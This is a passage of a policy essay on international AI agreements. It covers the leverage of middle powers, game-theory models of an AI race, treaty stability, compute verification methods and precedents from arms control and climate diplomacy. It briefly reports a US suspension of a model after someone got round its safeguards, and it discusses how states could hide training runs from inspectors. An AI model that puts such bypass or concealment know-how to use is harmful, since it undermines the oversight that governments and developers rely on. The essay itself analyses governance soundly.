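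The leverage might also disappear more gradually. According to the same reasoning, if American companies automated much of the German economy, Germany would lose bargaining power even without a superintelligence, because the companies could do without Germany more easily than Germany could do without them. This directly challenges Forethought's suggestion that wide use of American AI makes a country safer. With wide use, a cut-off would do more harm to both sides, and the side that can bear it longer has the advantage.

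The argument does not show that neutrality is better. If the United States lost control of a superintelligence, neutral Switzerland would suffer as much as allied Britain. And if one power is going to dominate, a country might reasonably prefer to have been on its side. So the wager is bad mostly compared with preventing the race, which the paper's proponents want but middle powers may be unable to do. France and Britain could threaten to use nuclear weapons against a project they feared, but the paper describes this as a shaky deterrent because the red line would be vague and the penalty would be total.

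It also depends on the very strong premise that AI will take over AI research. If progress slows before then, the patron will still need allies, and aligning with it will have the ordinary drawbacks that Chatham House describes, such as having to accept the patron's standards and suffering when its priorities change. Joining Pax Silica could be sensible in that case but a serious mistake if the premise holds. A government that doesn't know which to expect has some reason to prefer arrangements it can leave.

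### Whether access conflicts with restraint

In June the US government stopped the use of a powerful new model because someone had found a way round its safeguards. The pause resembled what safety campaigners ask for, but hardly anyone abroad welcomed it. Allied governments mostly asked for the model back. Narendra Modi called at the G7 summit for "broad and inclusive" access, and Britain wanted its exemption.

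This is only weak evidence that buyers would resist a real safety delay, because the order was a poor version of one. It targeted foreigners rather than a danger, followed no published test and left the companies unsure what would satisfy the government. A person could object to all of that and still want dangerous models held back. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the order "hasty and uninformed" and asked for clearer and stronger regulation. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) likewise supported a government power to block unsafe models, under a fair and transparent process. It also warned that applying the order's standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases.

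Other signs also point to a conflict. ECFR acknowledges that most middle powers prefer innovation to joint regulation, so it would leave governance for later. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a press list of 14 countries whose organisations gained access to Mythos Preview in June. Only five of them, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain, were on the Call for Control's launch list in September. The absent countries included France, India, Japan and South Korea. This is what one would expect if countries with access had more to lose by complaining, but the numbers are too small to show that access made governments reluctant, and France later held its own meeting on AI safety.

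Some ways of securing access make this worse than others. A state that has bought billions in shares of an AI company loses money when a safety test delays a release, and a state that hosts data centres wants them fully used. A club that builds its own frontier model adds another competitor, and would have to decide whether to delay its own release when an American rival did not.

A fallback has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, a coalition's businesses would lose 40 a year without a model, while the developer would lose 25, so the businesses would press their governments to give way. If an open or domestic model could replace three-quarters of the lost value, they would lose only 10, and the threat to exclude an untested model would become believable. The open model would need testing too, and it would replace less of the value each year if progress is fast.

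Early access for defenders can also support restraint. Anthropic's first 50 or so partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws while the company kept the model from the public. A power company in that group benefits from a later general release because it has more time to make repairs. Power companies in countries outside the group also benefit if the repairs reach the software they use. So a government can ask for early access for its hospitals and electricity grid, and a later release to everyone else, without contradicting itself.

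When the United States government lifted the order, Anthropic promised it expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the government was in a good position to ask because it had just shown that it could stop the sales. A smaller state has to ask for less, but if it is already negotiating over a data centre or a large government contract, it could request a promise of supply along with either test results before release or a place for its experts in the testing.

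## Whether states would keep an agreement

Nobody could force the United States or China to keep a promise about AI, so an agreement between them would last only as long as each preferred keeping it to breaking it. Each government's preference would depend largely on how dangerous it thinks a race would be and how much it trusts the other.

### A race between two states

Two equally strong states, A and B, each choose whether to race ahead with AI development or pace it with careful tests and delays. The table gives invented values for each state's gains, before counting losses from any catastrophe.

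| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A 6, B 6 | A 0, B 10 |
| A races | A 10, B 0 | A 5, B 5 |

If either state races, there is also a chance, q, of a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by 20. This reduces both states' expected payoffs by 20q, even if one of them was careful.

If A expects B to pace, A gets 6 by pacing and 10 − 20q by racing, so racing is better when q is below 0.2. If A expects B to race, A gets 5 − 20q by racing and −20q by pacing, so racing is better whatever the value of q, because the danger is the same either way.

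So when q is below 0.2, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does. At q = 0.1, both states race and get 3, although each would get 6 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace doesn't solve it, because each state gains by breaking the promise.

When q is above 0.2, each state prefers to pace if it trusts the other to do the same. At q = 0.3, a state that races alone gets 4, which is less than the 6 it would get if both paced. But a state that expects its rival to race will still race, and if both race, each gets −1. This game is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

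The greater the danger, the less trust a state needs. A does better by pacing if it thinks the chance that B will pace is above 5/(1 + 20q), which is about 71 percent when q is 0.3 and 45 percent when q is 0.5. But both states have to believe in the danger. If Washington puts q at 0.3 and Beijing puts it at 0.1, Beijing will race whatever it expects Washington to do, and Washington, knowing this, will race too. Evidence that persuades only one government would therefore not change the outcome.

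The example assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), which studies a similar game about AI that improves itself, also considers the case in which the risks add up. If a second racer doubled the danger in the example and B raced, A would lose 40q by racing too and 20q by pacing, so it would pace once q passed 0.25. Above that level, neither state would need to trust the other to pace. The paper suggests that the real risk probably lies between the two cases.

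Published models of the race differ more in their numbers than in their logic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, conclude that the race is a stag hunt after raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. They justify the increase by arguing that cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks, so a reader who doubts this need not accept the conclusion.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model, in which one state may be ahead and nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. It sets the chance that racing ends in catastrophe at 15 percent, drawing on surveys of AI researchers, and varies how bad the catastrophe would be. In the simpler example above, a 15 percent chance of losing 20 would not stop a race, because the expected loss of 3 is smaller than the 4 that a state gains by racing alone. The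 loss from a catastrophe would have to be more than about 27 to stop it.

The model has four possible outcomes. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If neither does, both race, and the temptation to race is strongest when they are nearly level. Between these extremes is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if it expects the other to pause too. In the fourth outcome, the leader pauses and the state behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake. This is close to what Trump fears, but in the model the leader still prefers to pause, since it has a good chance of winning anyway and wants to avoid the catastrophe.

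Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous, which would make a pause more likely. They cite opinion polls and open letters from researchers. This is weak support for a model in which only the beliefs of two governments count. Their paper is also an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group.

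States are just as uncertain about a rival's intentions. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, instead points to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan to pursue superintelligence and invest more than $53 billion. A company's plan is not a government's decision, but an American official who has to guess China's intentions may assume the worst. Two states that would both rather pace themselves could then end up racing by mistake.

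So far each state has chosen once, without seeing the other's choice. But B might discover that A was racing and join in early enough to keep up. A would then get 5 rather than 10, before counting the danger. If the chance of early discovery is d, racing brings A 10 − 5d − 20q on average. At q = 0.1, pacing becomes the better choice once d is above 0.4. Even with no danger, pacing would be better once d is above 0.8. Inspectors can therefore miss some violations, but they need to catch enough of them early, because a rival that discovers a decisive lead too late cannot respond.

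### Why a fifth state would leave

A deal between two states would soon need more members, since Scher and colleagues expect other countries to catch up within a couple of years. A larger agreement faces free riding, in which a state benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that treaties no outside authority can enforce achieve little when many countries share a resource.

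A simple version of Barrett's theory, from *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), shows why. Suppose that when a state restrains itself, it loses 10 and every state, including itself, gains 3. A state that is the only one to restrain itself then has a net loss of 7. The members of a treaty decide together, so they restrain themselves only if each of them gains overall.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
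|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 if they restrain themselves, so they don't | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0, because the other three stop |
| 5 | 5 | 12, because the other four continue |
| 10 | 20 | 27 |
| 100 | 290 | 297 |

Four members can keep an agreement because each one is indispensable. If one leaves, the remaining three would lose by continuing, so they stop and the state that left loses its gain of 2. If there is a fifth member, the other four would still benefit from restraint without it, so it can leave, avoid losing 10 through restraint and give up only the 3 that its own restraint had brought it. The four could threaten to stop in retaliation, but the fifth state knows that they would hurt themselves by doing so.

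The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here that ratio is 10/3, so the stable number is four, however many states exist. In a world of 100 states, each would get 290 if all of them showed restraint. Under the stable treaty, the four members get 2 each and every other state gets 12.

Barrett gets this result even when he assumes that every state obeys the treaties it signs, because a sovereign state is still free not to sign, or to leave. He also finds that very large treaties can sustain themselves only when there is little to gain from them. If one state's restraint costs it 149 and gives every state 1, a treaty with 150 members is stable, but each member has a net gain of only 1.

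Other economists have found similar limits. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes an earlier result by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis that a stable treaty has at most four members, under a common assumption about how costs and benefits rise. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, object that the consensus relies on particular formulas. They argue that large coalitions can be stable under other formulas, even when there is much to gain.

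The result is less discouraging for AI than for the environment. Only a few states could build frontier AI soon, so a treaty with four members might include most of them. The benefit may also depend on every capable state taking part. If Scher and colleagues are right that a single uncontrolled superintelligence could destroy everyone, restraint by nine out of ten capable states protects nobody. The tenth can't free-ride, because racing would destroy the safety it hoped to get from the others' restraint. The states then face a stag hunt again, in which each needs to trust all the others. Barrett's model fits misuse better, since every additional state that secures its models removes some opportunities for criminals.

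### Penalties, benefits and unequal states

Trade penalties can make a larger treaty stable. In the example, a state gains 7 by leaving any treaty with five or more members. If the other members would respond with trade restrictions that lower its payoff by more than 7, it will stay.

A small group may not be able to penalize outsiders enough to make them join. Suppose each member's trade restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.5. Four members can impose a penalty of only 2, which outsiders will ignore. Fifteen can impose 7.5, and from then on every remaining state does better by joining. The founders could therefore write a treaty that takes effect only when fifteen states have ratified it, so that no state has to restrain itself while the group is too small. Members would also lose some trade themselves, which this example leaves out.

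The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries outside it, and nearly every country has joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such restrictions. Barrett cautions that trade restrictions don't fully explain the Montreal Protocol's success, because industrial countries gained so much from banning these chemicals that each would have wanted to do so even if others did not. The treaty mainly had to attract poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries that hadn't joined.

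Members can also offer a benefit that outsiders don't get. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes proposals to link environmental treaties to cooperation on technology, so that a country that refuses to protect the environment loses access to shared research. In the models it reviews, this increases the number of countries that cooperate. The MIRI draft uses supervised access to chips in the same way. Such a benefit would persuade Brazil more easily than the United States, which already has the chips.

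Differences between states can help too. Suppose one state is so exposed to catastrophe that it gains 12, rather than 3, whenever any state restrains itself. It will restrain itself without a treaty, since it gains 12 and gives up only 10. It can also pay another state 8 to do the same. The other state loses 7 by restraining itself, so the payment leaves it 1 better off, and the paying state is 4 better off. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), a study of space debris, cites later work by Barrett and by McGinty in which unequal costs and benefits allow larger treaties.

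An agreement with many members may still achieve little. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* also describes work by Pavlova and de Zeeuw, who found large stable coalitions only when they included countries that contributed little to the common good. A ban on superintelligence signed by a hundred states without an AI developer would have the same flaw, since they would all keep it only because they had nothing to give up.

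### How inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that states use their declared computing power as they claim, and that nobody has undeclared computing power. The table compares the main methods, which would work best together.

| Method | What it detects | What it misses | What it reveals | Does it work today? |
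|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for data centres | Sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents | Smaller sites and some hidden ones | Location and rough size | Yes, for large sites |
| Tracking chips | New chips that go missing | Chips sold before tracking began | Who has how many chips, and where | Manual counts do; remote checks need more secure chips |
| Checking declared workloads | Training that doesn't match the records | Work on undeclared chips | Possibly code, data and models | Not yet against a determined state |
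| Inspecting sites | Extra chips, missing chips and tampering | Undeclared sites and events between visits | Equipment, and possibly trade secrets | Yes, with a lot of labour |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites, false records and banned research | Small projects with loyal staff | Whatever the staff know | Yes, but nobody knows how well |

#### Searching for data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain why larger computing sites are harder to hide. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

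Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors could not rule out a hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They rely partly on a test of a computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This was a single small test, and intelligence agencies may find more, but a state that deliberately hides a site could also be harder to catch than the sample suggests. Electricity records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines and factories also use a lot of power day and night.

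Whether this is good enough depends on the limit the agreement sets. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take a little over a day, so searching for buildings can't enforce the MIRI draft's ban. The same 10,000 chips would take about four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and 1,000 chips would take more than three years. A higher limit is much easier to verify, but it permits more capable models.

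#### Tracking chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, because small sites are hard to find. They also expect developers to get better at training one model across many sites, so that several ordinary-looking data centres could do the work of one large one.

Inspectors would register each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. This is practical because few companies are involved. Besides ASML and TSMC, only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the method to remain effective for the coming years. As a last resort, governments could stop chip production.

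Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the others, but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for many small secret data centres, though it doesn't mean that anyone has one with a million chips.

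Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by measuring how quickly it responds, because a chip in Shanghai cannot respond to a server in Oslo as fast as one in Stockholm can. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could fake its responses, so this method needs tamper-resistant chips.

#### Checking declared workloads

A data centre could keep a record of everything its chips do. Inspectors would rerun parts of the recorded work on a separate computer that both sides trust and check that the results match. They would then add up the time the chips spent on verified work and see how much chip time was unaccounted for.

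A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of them, 360,000 remain unaccounted for. Training a model at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes only about 280,000 chip-hours, so the unaccounted-for hours could hide a banned model. A model of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 28 million, so the operator would have to hide 360,000 chip-hours every month for more than six years.

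Inspectors could also read the data that passes between chips, or compare a data centre's power use with what its records imply. Another option is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could run a model that answers users' questions but couldn't efficiently work with outside chips to train a large model. They think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology.

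Most of the other techniques are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get round the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Some of that research is under way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. This would remove one obstacle to verification between rivals who suspect each other's hardware. Inspectors would still have to analyse the records, and the method doesn't deal with undeclared chips.

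#### Inspections and people

Scher and Thiergart point out that giving inspectors access can often replace technology. If inspectors can walk into a data centre, count the chips and install cameras, they don't need chips that report their own location. States could allow this access immediately if they were willing, although it is a particular problem for open societies. The MIRI draft relies on inspectors having such access, and they would be continuously present at first.

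*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as usable now, but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. It cites Brundage and colleagues, who consider the strictest form of auditing "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That form combines visits at short notice, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception.

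Whistleblowers can reveal what cameras would miss, including undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A large American company would find it hard to keep thousands of employees quiet, whereas a small military project in a one-party state might be able to keep a violation secret.

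The MIRI draft would also restrict research, and people are the best source of information on that too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes 28 ways to check such limits. Inspectors would have some idea where to look, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can advance the frontier. But the paper predicts that AI will do more of the research, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation.

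Even perfect verification would only show that a state had obeyed the rule as written. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors might prove that a model scored below an agreed level on a test even if nobody knew whether that level was safe.

### Punishing a breach and ending the agreement

States that discover a breach need a response they would want to carry out. One theoretical strategy is to abandon the agreement permanently after a single violation. Barrett shows that this threat isn't credible, because everyone would still be better off restarting the agreement after a breach. He prefers a strategy called Getting-Even, in which the punishment matches the offence. If A breaks the rules for two months, B may break them for two months while A complies, and then both return to the agreement.

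This would work badly for AI. Letting B race for two months as compensation would repeat the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. A better penalty would withhold something else from the offender, such as chip deliveries, while both sides kept to the agreed pace. But the other side may not control the offender's chip supply, especially if the offender is the United States.

States also need to know how restraint would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines treaties on nuclear arms, warships, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Most of their provisions on ending concern a state that wants to leave early.

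This gap matters more for AI because many supporters of a pause see it as temporary. Finke suggests judging a condition for relaxing the limits by four standards:

- Accuracy means that the condition reflects the real danger, even if companies try to meet it on paper.
- Preservation of sovereignty means that a government can leave if its assessment changes.
- Verifiability means that everyone can tell when the condition holds.
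- Precedent means that earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

He ranks them in that order, assuming the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The standards often conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI has become safe. Developers who expected no renewal could also spend the final months preparing to race. A panel of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments may not want to let it decide when they can resume.

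Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, the members could leave in time to stay ahead.

The same clause could help a member that plans to cheat. That member could prepare chips and buildings while still in the agreement, then give notice and start training four months later. The notice period would protect the others only if inspectors watched for such preparations. Still, a state that fears being trapped may refuse to join, so some right to leave is probably unavoidable.

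### Evidence that an agreement could hold

The race model suggests looking first at what the American and Chinese governments believe. If officials from both countries tested the same AI model separately and reached similar conclusions about its dangers, that would be better evidence that they would keep an agreement than any speech about human control. The evidence would be stronger still if each government delayed a valuable model from its own country because of such a test.

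States could test how well verification works before they sign an agreement. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for exercises in which experts try to defeat the checks. A government could let one team conceal a training run in a real data centre and see how often, and how soon, inspectors found it. In the example with a 10 percent risk, inspectors would have to find the run early more than 40 percent of the time. The actual detection rate is unknown, but a method that failed nine times out of ten would give a worried government little reason to keep the agreement. A second exercise could test whether searchers can find a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips.

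Progress in tracing existing chips is easier to measure. If investigators reduced the number of chips without a known owner from about a million to a few tens of thousands, a secret project would have far fewer to draw on. Greater secrecy about chip sales, or more smuggling, would be evidence that secret projects were becoming easier to supply.

A small breach would be a good test of the relationship between two governments. One might report an incident late, for example, and the other might ask why. If the first government explained and both kept sharing information, they would have some reason to expect that a larger agreement could survive mistakes.

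Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, whose argument Barrett discusses, think that states keep most of their treaties because they avoid the ones that would demand much of them. Even a perfect record of compliance would therefore be weak evidence that states would keep a demanding agreement. If the United States and China faithfully exchanged incident reports for several years, that would be welcome, but it would not show that either would hold back a model that could put it ahead. The best evidence would be a case in which one of them held back such a model and the other could check that it had.

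## Whether smaller states can move larger ones

Smaller states' plans for AI, such as the Call for Control, would achieve little unless the United States and China eventually changed their conduct. Small countries have often tried to change how large ones act on nuclear weapons, landmines and the climate, and the results give some idea of what to expect.

*Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969), the political scientist Robert Keohane's review of books on small states and alliances, classifies states by how much their leaders think they can affect the international system. The leaders of a middle power think it can have an effect only through a small group, an alliance or an international organisation. The leaders of a small power think it can have one only in a group so large that no single member has much influence over it. But Keohane thought small states could use international organisations to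 shape common ideas of proper conduct, even if they couldn't force anyone to follow them.

Long (2017), in *Small States, Great Power*, is more hopeful. He writes that a small state can draw power from something of its own (such as oil or a canal), from the help of a larger ally, and from joint action with other states. Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2017), in *Small State Foreign Policy*, add that a small state can become influential on one or two subjects if it neglects most of the others. Small states have few diplomats and little to offer in exchange for votes, and they often know less than the other side. They also have too little in common to form a natural bloc.

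### Ireland and the spread of the bomb

In September 1958 Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, asked the UN General Assembly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had them at the time. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he soon proposed a bargain in which the nuclear powers would not supply the weapons to anyone else, and other countries would not develop them as long as a suspension of nuclear tests lasted.

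The National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war* reports that the United States wanted to keep its options for sharing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, and that its diplomats at first opposed the proposal. But O'Driscoll (2025) recounts that the US ambassador to the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, warned in November 1958 that the proposal had "great appeal" and that the United States and its allies would struggle to oppose it publicly.

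Aiken withdrew his first draft after many states abstained on part of it, and he returned with a new one each year. The Soviet Union abstained in 1959 and the United States in 1960. In 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted his third resolution. It called on nuclear states not to give others control of their weapons, which still allowed the United States to keep its own weapons on allied soil. *Ireland Frank Aiken's early steps to contain nuclear proliferation* credits Ireland's neutrality with helping it work with both sides. Ireland also put unusual effort into the campaign. *Report from Seán Ronan to Con Cremin* (Ronan, 1961) records that Aiken brought extra staff to Ireland's UN mission.

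Seven more years passed before the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ready, and the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of it. By then China had tested a bomb, and the United States had dropped a plan for a nuclear fleet shared with its allies. Both superpowers wanted fewer nuclear rivals, so Aiken did not have to change their aims. He had given them a bargain and some wording, and he may have helped them reach the treaty sooner.

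The treaty also required little of the five recognised nuclear powers, which kept their arsenals and made only a vague promise to negotiate disarmament. The states that gave up the chance to acquire the bomb made the main sacrifice. The Irish Times' *Nuclear threat is more real than at any time* (2025) calls the treaty arguably Ireland's most important diplomatic achievement, but notes that four more states have since acquired nuclear weapons.

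### Swedish seismologists

Instruments in other countries can record the waves that an underground nuclear test sends through the earth, but it is hard to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Experts from Sweden, Canada and Japan began discussing this problem informally in Tokyo in June 1972, according to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body where governments negotiated arms control. In 1976 Sweden proposed that the whole committee set up an expert group, and the committee agreed on 22 July, according to Console's *The GSE Story*.

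The group's task was to work out how countries could cooperate to detect tests. It had no mandate to negotiate a ban, so governments that wanted to keep testing could let their scientists join, and both superpowers did. Swedish scientists chaired it, and Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian, was its scientific secretary for all of its twenty years, according to NORSAR, the seismic institute he directed. The experts designed a network of stations, agreed on ways to exchange data and tried out the system around the world.

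None of this persuaded the large powers to stop testing. By the late 1960s seismologists could detect explosions about as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, but the tests continued for more than twenty years. The politics changed only at the end of the Cold War, when Russia, France and the United States suspended their tests. According to the Acronym Institute, negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994 under instructions to take the experts' work into account. The treaty was open for signature by September 1996.

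That treaty has never entered into force. The United States and China signed but have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network exists anyway, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The Swedish proposal therefore helped much more with verifying a ban than with achieving one.

Sweden could do this because it had skilled politicians and diplomats as well as technical competence, according to *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2013). Some of that competence came from Sweden's research on a nuclear bomb of its own, which continued until the 1960s.

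### British warheads and Norwegian inspectors

From 2007 Norway and Britain worked on the harder problem of how foreign inspectors could confirm that a nuclear power had dismantled a warhead, as promised, without learning how to build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway make nuclear weapons and forbids Norway to seek such help.

In a 2009 exercise, Norway and Britain swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear power and Britons the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the bomb material. The scientists also developed a device called an information barrier, which measures the radiation from a closed container and compares it with the expected result. It shows only a green or red light, so the inspectors get an answer without seeing the measurements.

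The British government wanted to know whether it could one day disarm in a way that others would believe, so its interests overlapped with Norway's. Norway's involvement helped because a method that only nuclear powers had designed might not convince anyone else. The United States and Sweden later joined them in a larger exercise at a British air base in 2017.

No real warhead has gone through the procedure, and in 2021 Britain raised the limit on its stockpile. In the trials, inspectors could follow a container from one room to the next but could not be certain that it had held a genuine warhead to begin with. AI inspectors would face the same doubt about whether the model they were testing was the genuine one.

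### Treaties without the large powers

Canada began the push for a treaty banning landmines before the large powers had agreed to one. In October 1996 its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban that had not yet been written. Norway hosted the final negotiations in Oslo, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States wanted exceptions, including one for mines defending South Korea. The other governments refused, and 122 states signed the treaty without the United States.

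The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the open trade in mines has almost stopped. Even the United States, which refused to join, used hardly any for decades afterward. But it kept a stockpile, and in 2024 it supplied mines to Ukraine, which Russia had already mined heavily. Russia, China, India and Pakistan are also outside the treaty, as Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* (2026) notes.

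#### The withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries border Russia. Finland's Foreign Ministry attributes its country's withdrawal to defence needs after Russia's attack on Ukraine, and says Finland remains committed to the treaty's humanitarian aims (*Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*). Finland is now buying mines again, and the first Finnish-made models should be ready in 2027, according to Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* (2026).

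These governments had kept a promise that Russia never made. Giving up the weapon seemed a small sacrifice while a Russian attack seemed unlikely, but they wanted it back once an attack seemed more likely. Eight months after Finland left, its president helped to launch the Call for Control. He would have to expect similar pressure on any AI agreement that a dangerous neighbour refused to join.

Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. It hosted the negotiations, and Finland joined only in 2012, so the Norwegian government may feel more attached to the treaty. Fear of a neighbour is a strong reason to leave, but governments with a similar neighbour can still decide differently.

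The withdrawal rules of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention may have encouraged early exits. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. Ukraine's president signed a withdrawal law in July 2025, but Ukraine can't leave while the war lasts. A government that expects a war and wants mines for it therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. An AI treaty that suspended withdrawals during a crisis would create the same incentive.

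#### The nuclear ban

Supporters of a ban on nuclear weapons copied much of the landmine campaign. Norway hosted a conference on the weapons' humanitarian effects in 2013, and four years later most UN members adopted a treaty. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nuclear powers boycotted the talks because they wanted to keep their weapons. Norway, which relies on NATO's nuclear protection, also boycotted them.

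The treaty gave campaigners a legal text to cite, and some investors have dropped companies that make nuclear weapons. But no nuclear power has given up a warhead because of it.

The same method worked better for landmines than for nuclear weapons because countries could reduce the danger from mines by acting on their own. Cambodia benefits from clearing the mines in its own fields, whatever the United States does. The countries that joined the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons to give up, so it left them in as much danger as before.

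### Island states and the climate

Small island states had almost no emissions to cut. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, they campaigned to limit global warming to 1.5 °C because they expected rising seas to make some of their islands uninhabitable. The large emitters preferred 2 °C. The islands obtained a scientific review of the question, and by the Paris summit of 2015 the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, Tony de Brum, had brought together a coalition that included the EU and the United States.

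The Paris Agreement commits governments to keep warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. In return, small island states had to accept the United States' demand that the accompanying decision rule out using the article on loss and damage as a basis for liability or compensation.

The 1.5 °C goal changed what scientists studied and how governments and companies set their targets, but global emissions kept rising, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial times. The large emitters had accepted the goal in the Paris Agreement, which lets each country choose its own cuts, and the United States has now left that agreement for a second time.

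Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 300,000 people, took up an idea from a group of law students and asked the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on states' duties over climate change. A state can normally bring another before that court only if both accept its jurisdiction, but a majority of the Assembly can ask for advice without the consent of the states concerned. More than 130 countries sponsored the request, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote in 2023. At the hearings, large emitters including the United States and China argued that the climate treaties already set out their main duties.

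In July 2025 the judges went further, finding unanimously that states also have a duty under general international law to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that breaches this duty may owe reparation. They added that a government can be responsible if it fails to take proper care in regulating private companies. The opinion is not binding, and no large emitter has paid Vanuatu anything because of it. But lawyers can cite it in national courts, which can make binding orders.

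That last finding could matter for AI. A majority of the Assembly could ask the court what a government owes other countries when a company on its territory runs AI agents that attack them. The judges would have a precedent from 1949, when the court held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships and killed sailors. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate the rights of others. The word "knowingly" would make it harder to hold a state responsible when even the developer doesn't know what its agents are doing. An opinion would also take years, and the United States could ignore it.

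### How a norm spreads

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink offered an explanation for why some of these campaigns grow so quickly. In their account, a few committed people first persuade some governments to accept a new standard of conduct, or norm. Once enough governments have accepted it, others follow much faster, because they want approval and don't want to stand out. Eventually people take the norm for granted, as most countries now do with women's right to vote.

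Women's suffrage spread faster once about a third of states had adopted it. Campaigners took from 1848 to 1930 to persuade the first twenty states, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years, including some with no domestic campaign for it. Support for the landmine ban also reached about a third of governments, or about 60, in May 1997, and then doubled by December.

A third of today's UN members is 65 countries. Just over 30 leaders supported the Call for Control at the end of October 2026, about half that threshold. The New Delhi declaration exceeded it with 89 countries, but the declaration imposes no duties, so governments have nothing difficult to imitate.

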